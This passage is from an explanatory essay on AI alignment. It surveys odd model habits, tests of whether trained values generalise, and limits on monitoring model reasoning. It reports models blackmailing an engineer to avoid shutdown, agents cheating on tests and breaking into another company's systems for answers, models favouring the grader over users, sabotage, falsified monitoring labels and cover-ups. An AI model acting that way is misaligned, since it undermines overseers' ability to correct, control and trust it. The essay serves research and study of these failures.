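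OpenAI identified the reward that favoured mentions of goblins but didn't explain why a reward for playful nerdiness would favour goblins over, say, robots or dice. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Claude's drift toward spiritual talk

In an experiment described in Anthropic's system card, researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation,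 and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to settle into from different starting points. It says the behaviour emerged without intentional training. The same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

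Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, in Astral Codex Ten, compares these conversations between two Claudes to repeatedly asking an image generator to copy a picture. Each copy adds a bias too slight to notice in one picture, but after hundreds of copies the bias has taken over. He suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the most natural character with those traits was "kind of a hippie". Two Claudes with that character and nothing else to do would reinforce it in each other.

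If, for illustration, each reply were 10% more spiritual than the last, a conversation would be about 17 times as spiritual after 30 replies, but only about twice after seven. This would fit another Anthropic result, that when the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began.

In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic both say the behaviour surprised them, but they disagree about how much Alexander's account explains. Bowman thinks it is about right. Fish isn't surprised that two copies end up at some extreme, but he would not have guessed that it would nearly always be this one. He also points out that the conversations move through distinct phases, from philosophy to manic joy to near silence. If each reply simply exaggerated the one before, we might expect the philosophy to keep getting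 deeper or the joy to keep growing.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, suggest that the drift comes from the dynamics of dialogue, not from any particular model. They had copies of seven models exchange 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Qwen reached the spiritual phase within the first half of the conversation, but Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Dialogue therefore can't be the whole cause. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate controversial topics, and found that the debates tended to end in a style particular to that model.

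The endpoint also changes between versions of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (about 50%). *Section 7* of the summary adds that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but repetitive talk about the conversation itself, rather than emoji or bliss.

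These differences suggest that something in training determines where the conversations go, but nobody has isolated it. As Bowman points out, the Claude models differ in their pretraining, data and later training, so comparing them reveals little about the cause. A developer could test Alexander's theory by training two copies of one model, with only one trained to be warm and curious, and letting each talk to itself.

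### Nonsense replies to rare tokens

An older case of odd behaviour has a clearer explanation. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that certain strings of text made early GPT models behave bizarrely. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other strings led to insults or evasive replies.

The cause was a mismatch between the text used to choose the models' tokens and the text used to train them. Before training a model, engineers use a separate program to build a list of tokens from strings that occur often in a sample of text. The sample apparently included many pages from a Reddit forum where users took turns counting upward, so several of their usernames, including SolidGoldMagikarp, became tokens. But those names hardly ever appeared in the training text, so training left the numbers that represented these tokens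 close to their random starting values. A user who typed one gave the network an input it had almost never processed before.

This explains why the replies were nonsense, but not why GPT-3 produced the word "distribute". OpenAI's later models used a different list of tokens, and most of these strings stopped causing problems.

### Whether strange output shows a strange goal

A system can produce strange results without having a goal. Rogero describes networks that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognizing which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. The networks did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This is the same kind of shortcut as cheating on a test, but it would be odd to say that the networks had a goal involving hospitals.

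If these habits were goals, the models would find new ways to pursue them when blocked, as Stockfish does. Nobody has reported GPT-5.5 steering conversations toward subjects that would let it mention goblins. Claude's spiritual talk is harder to judge. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, Claude described the conversations as joyous and said they should continue. But a model might say that about many pleasant conversations without trying to bring them about, and the copies that could leave early did so. The safety tests are better evidence of a pull toward spiritual talk, because the model had a different task in those tests.

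The drift also hasn't made models more dangerous, as far as anyone has measured. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models gave safer answers to harmful requests after talking to themselves, with the largest gains after conversations that ended in bliss. They are cautious about attributing this to the bliss, since a conversation about arithmetic also helped one of the models.

Cheating is the odd behaviour that looks most like the pursuit of a goal. Rogero reports that agents often look for another way to cheat when developers block the first, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to find test answers. The models don't seem to cheat only because they misunderstand the task. In a 2025 test by METR, an independent evaluator, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. Rogero also describes an experiment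 in which OpenAI's o3 had to choose between what people had asked for and what it had learned an automatic grader would reward. It strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and more so as training progressed.

If these models have a goal, it is something like getting a high score. Their developers didn't intend that, but it is easy to understand, since students copy homework for much the same reason. The models that turned hostile after training on insecure code also had motives that people could recognize.

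### Explaining behaviour afterwards and predicting it beforehand

In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for two incidents of misconduct by its agents. It may find one later, as it did for the goblins, and most of the misbehaviour that researchers have documented has an identifiable cause. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that strange drives, like the invention of sucralose, would be very hard to predict beforehand, not that they have no cause.

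How well the cases support this depends on how precise a prediction has to be. Theorists expected training on approval to produce flattery, and training on test scores to produce cheating. Someone who knew about the Nerdy reward might have guessed that it would give the model some verbal tic, but hardly anyone would have guessed that the tic would involve goblins. The researchers who knew Claude best did not expect it to fall into meditative silence.

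Even a general prediction is often useful. A company that expects cheating can look for loopholes in its tasks without knowing which one a model will find. But it can't prepare like this for a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought of. Nobody predicted the goblins or the spiritual talk, so both support the pessimists' case, at least as examples of unforeseen habits. They are much weaker evidence that unforeseen drives will be inhuman, since people have been writing about goblins and cosmic unity for centuries.

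Explanations can also come too late to prevent a problem. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it discovered the cause of the goblins, so it had to tell the model in its coding tool not to mention them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case. While using a model built for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved the training before letting some people use the model again. This is a reasonable way to handle a system that people can still switch off, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a system that people can't switch off.

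OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing answers from the model's training, and it could have done so before releasing the model if it had known which words to look for. A program could check every word, so nobody would need to know this in advance. That would help with habits that show up in a model's vocabulary. But a drive that affected only which plans a model preferred could go unnoticed for much longer than goblins in an answer about software.

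## Whether trained values hold in new situations and under further training

Developers need the values they train into a model to guide it in situations they never thought to include in training, and to last while they train it on harder work. Pessimists doubt that either will happen. No one can safely check this on a superintelligence, but researchers have begun to measure how much training in one kind of situation changes a model's behaviour in another.

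### Teaching reasons as well as answers

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In one scenario, an AI told to serve American interests reads a company's emails. It learns that an employee named Kyle will soon wipe it and that he is having an affair. It can threaten to expose the affair or let him go ahead with the wipe.

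*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and averaged its rate of misconduct over three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
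| None | None | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near copies in which the assistant also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of near copies with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the first set of near copies reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed an assistant resisting a very similar temptation. The researchers then generated new examples with instructions added to the prompt, such as to think carefully and oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant in the new examples still resisted the temptation but was more likely to reason about its values, and training on them reduced misconduct far more.

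In the conversations about advice, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to talk about it. Although these conversations were much less like the tests, training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text made up of near copies of the tests. After this training, a model that read Kyle's emails listed its options and let the wipe go ahead. It wrote that its goal didn't justify blackmail. Carlsmith hopes for this kind of refusal, which concerns the action and not the outcome.

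The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on near copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits. Anthropic had trained the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A company that relied on the blackmail test would have wrongly thought it had solved the problem, the mistake Gillen warned about with his cargo ship.

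### Changing what the model expects of an AI

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded similar behavior, or training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect. They prefer the third explanation, that safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and so taught the model little about how to behave when it could send emails and use other tools. They think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and did what AIs do in such stories.

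This fits Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, as does the team's finding that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the explanation is right, the drive behind the blackmail was unintended but explainable, since it came from science fiction.

Changing the stories should then change the behaviour. The researchers took a pretrained model and trained it on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to target blackmail. Some of the stories showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and handled self-criticism calmly. Adding about 12,000 of these stories cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the characters' psychology mattered or whether any stories about kind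 AIs would have worked as well.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a series that summarizes papers, covers other experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, adding documents about well-behaved AI, the method Tice and colleagues tested, reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. In another, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state constitutional principles when it reflected on a conversation, but didn't train the behaviour itself. Its dishonesty score on a fabrication test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the internal directions this training had added, the score rose to 0.22, so the model seems to have been using the principles and not just reciting them. They concede that misbehaviour a model has practised a lot might not involve the internal activity they studied.

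*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the problem of underdetermination. Before teaching models to behave well, the researchers trained them on documents about a written specification of their values. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values, even though their later training in good behaviour was identical. This supports MIRI's claim that the same good behaviour fits more than one set of values. But the differences in values came from documents the developers had chosen, not from accidents of training.

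The values may still attach to a character more firmly than to the whole model. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, and the team doesn't know how to remove it.

### How far the improvements reach

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), also from Anthropic, is much less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it had released since Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently hadn't solved the problem.

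The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method generalized poorly, and they arrived at better ones by trying many variants. They don't fully understand why training on documents teaches the constitution better than training on chats. So a developer can make values carry over, but has to find out by experiment which training does this, which is a problem if nobody can stage the situations that matter most.

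Fixes for a known fault seem to work fairly well in new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of these faults already had a public test, and pessimists worry about drives that nobody has thought to test for.

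Researchers keep finding faults that older tests didn't cover. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. A person could have done any of these things for ordinary reasons, so the cases are evidence of gaps in trained values but not of anything inhuman in their place.

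Values can also weaken within a single conversation, without any new training. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that during emotional conversations, models drift along the internal direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters, and that this drift is associated with more harmful answers.

Good scores may also overstate how well a model behaves if it knows it is being tested. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws on Anthropic's work on this problem in a Claude Sonnet model. Kutasov and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models couldn't have read about the test, though they might still have noticed that its story about an affair and a shutdown looked contrived.

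### Which values held when OpenAI's agents went out of bounds

OpenAI's chief scientist is also unsure that training conveys values reliably. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, argues that the process that produces machine intelligence is so different from the one that produced ours that we can't assume it will generalize from human principles as a person would. He distinguishes goal alignment, which means trying to accomplish the task a person sets, from value alignment, which means holding general principles and acting reasonably on them when instructions are unclear, conflict or don't cover the situation.

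Suppose someone asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests by morning. An agent with goal alignment will work hard at that. Its value alignment determines whether it will also leave a colleague's files alone when nobody has mentioned them. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run, because more capable systems will work in settings less and less like their training.

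Developers mainly use two kinds of method to produce good conduct. One is to make it part of the reward. While the model practises tasks, a grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written specification and adjusts the reward. Pachocki says this works very well in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the graders covered and how the model generalizes from them.

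His example is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents followed a rule against social engineering (manipulating people to get access to a system), but they took other actions that were outside the scope of their task and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

So the agents kept to a specific prohibition but not to the broader principle behind it. We would expect this if training had taught them a list of forbidden acts, and Carlsmith's critics expect prohibitions to fail this way. But the incident doesn't show how firmly the agents held to the prohibition. They may have followed it because they had learned it thoroughly, or because they didn't need to trick anyone.

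The other kind of method relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Developers add documents that encourage good values, or steer the model toward the well-behaved characters it can already simulate. The experiments with stories and constitutions are examples of this method. Pachocki thinks the weakness of this approach is that the good values may not survive a lot of further training on very hard objectives.

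### What training on hard tasks could do to good values

Pachocki worries that a model could keep its principled-sounding thoughts but learn to bend them toward whatever the task requires, which is known as motivated reasoning. Rewarding success could be enough to cause this, even if no one rewarded bad values.

Suppose a model being trained on hard problems has a rule against opening other people's files. In 95% of attempts, it follows the rule and succeeds 10% of the time. In the other 5%, it makes the excuse that the owners wouldn't mind, opens the files, and succeeds 80% of the time. If each round of training makes a way of thinking more common in proportion to its success rate, attempts with the excuse will grow from 5% of the total to 30%, then 77%, then 96%. These numbers are invented, and real training moves in smaller steps, but it would push in the same direction. Throughout training,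 the model might still write that it cares what the owners want.

In *AI 2027*, the assistant loses its honesty in much this way. Pachocki thinks something similar probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. He is interpreting a few incidents and doesn't present an experiment that isolates the cause.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good values persist through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, training three of them on documents about the constitution, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning. Those three continued to score better than the fourth on tests of misconduct, on questions about the constitution and in the automated audit.

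However, the further training used tasks that reward harmlessness, so the reward encouraged the same behavior as the documents, unlike in Pachocki's scenario, where the two conflict. For the same reason, the experiment does little to rule out that training for skills had damaged the model's values and led to the blackmail, which is one of the explanations the team rejected. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating. They think developers must also make sure the rewards agree with the constitution.

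Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, he thinks it would be close but that he would probably pick Claude. This suggests he doesn't expect reflection to turn that model's values alien.

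### Whether long reinforcement learning makes models less human-like

Pretraining teaches a model to write as people do, but reinforcement learning on hard tasks rewards whatever solves them. Enough reinforcement learning might produce a model that no longer thinks in ways people can follow. If so, the argument that human text gives models recognizable motives would weaken as this training continued.

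The best evidence is about how much of a model's thinking appears in its written reasoning. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish this reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this reasoning less and less. According to Lindsey, OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

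Reinforcement learning is only part of the explanation. Pachocki gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- They have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they don't reason in words at all.

The last of these would make a model harder to read even if developers did no reinforcement learning, because it doesn't depend on long training on hard tasks.

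People constantly think without words, so doing so doesn't make a model inhuman. It removes one way to check the model's motives, but doesn't show that they have changed. The misconduct that researchers attribute to training on hard tasks also looks human. People have long engaged in motivated reasoning and covered up forbidden actions, and Lindsey lists such cover-ups among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other systems.

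The evidence on either side is thin. Marks and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that their theory of characters was becoming less accurate, but developers have done a great deal of reinforcement learning since then. Researchers could test the theory better by taking snapshots of one model before, during and after long training on hard tasks. They could then check whether the internal features that represent familiar characters, such as the villain in the insecure-code experiments, still control the model's behaviour as strongly.

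### Stable goals or inconsistent mistakes

People who worry that trained values will give way to alien ones assume that a capable model will steadily pursue some set of values. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) question this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, suggesting that a model's failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

To tell these apart, they asked models the same question many times. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 110 is consistently wrong, as a system with the wrong goal would be. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half makes errors of the same size but is right on average. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with the formula

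error = bias² + variance

where bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the model that always says 110, and 1 for the model that alternates.

The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, which were about equally successful.

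Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but there was a noisy trend toward less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, the networks' ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

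If advanced AIs fail in this way, they are less likely to steadily fill the universe with squiggles or to steadily pursue human values. A very powerful system could still do enormous harm by accident.

The measurements are weaker evidence about goals than they first seem, because variance's share of a model's error can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. For example, if bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance falls from 20 to 10, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. On the hardest questions, variance similarly shrank more slowly than bias as the Qwen3 models grew.

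A model can also make inconsistent mistakes while pursuing a constant goal, just as a chess player who always wants to win may blunder differently in every game. To find out whether a model has a stable goal, we would have to check whether its different actions serve the same end, which we can't learn from a wrong answer to a physics question.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit of their study, which is that they chose tasks where they thought the training reward didn't differ meaningfully from what people wanted. They worry that where the two do differ, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the faulty reward more reliably. Some models already cheat on tests in most of their attempts, which looks like this kind of error. The results are therefore evidence against strange goals appearing for no reason,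 but not against models learning goals that training rewards by mistake.

A system might also learn to reduce the random variation in its own errors. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world usually can't average several attempts, because its first action may be impossible to undo. But it can check a plan before carrying it out, and most models became slightly less incoherent when allowed more reasoning.

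### Results that would favour each side

Both sides could learn most from forecasts of how a new model's values will hold up. Before testing the model, its developers would use only what they know about its training to write down which values they expect it to keep in which unfamiliar situations, and how often they expect it to fail to keep them. Outsiders would choose some of the situations. If such forecasts were regularly right, MIRI would have a hard time maintaining that nobody can foresee what training produces. Its position would be much stronger if the forecasts kept failing even after developers had studied several generations of models.

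Developers can't yet reliably predict how trained values will generalize. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Kutasov and colleagues correctly predicted that documents about the constitution would improve behaviour in situations the constitution doesn't mention. However, they predicted only the direction of the change, not how much misconduct would remain.

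Researchers could also learn from repeating the persistence test with a reward that conflicts with the documents. They would train a model on the constitution, then reward it only for solving very hard tasks, some of which it could solve more easily by breaking a rule. Optimists would expect the model to keep refusing to break rules, at least if its early training was good enough. If Pachocki's worry is justified, the model would break more rules as training went on, while its explanations still sounded principled.

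Even if a model's trained values gave way, it might only cheat or flatter, which are familiar behaviors. To support the stronger claim about alien goals, researchers would need to find models that persistently pursue something no one can connect to either the reward or human writing.

All these tests would have to include cases where the model believes nobody is watching, because Pachocki considers it crucial that future AIs keep human values even then. Such cases are becoming harder to arrange as models show less of their thinking in words, so Lindsey's team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.
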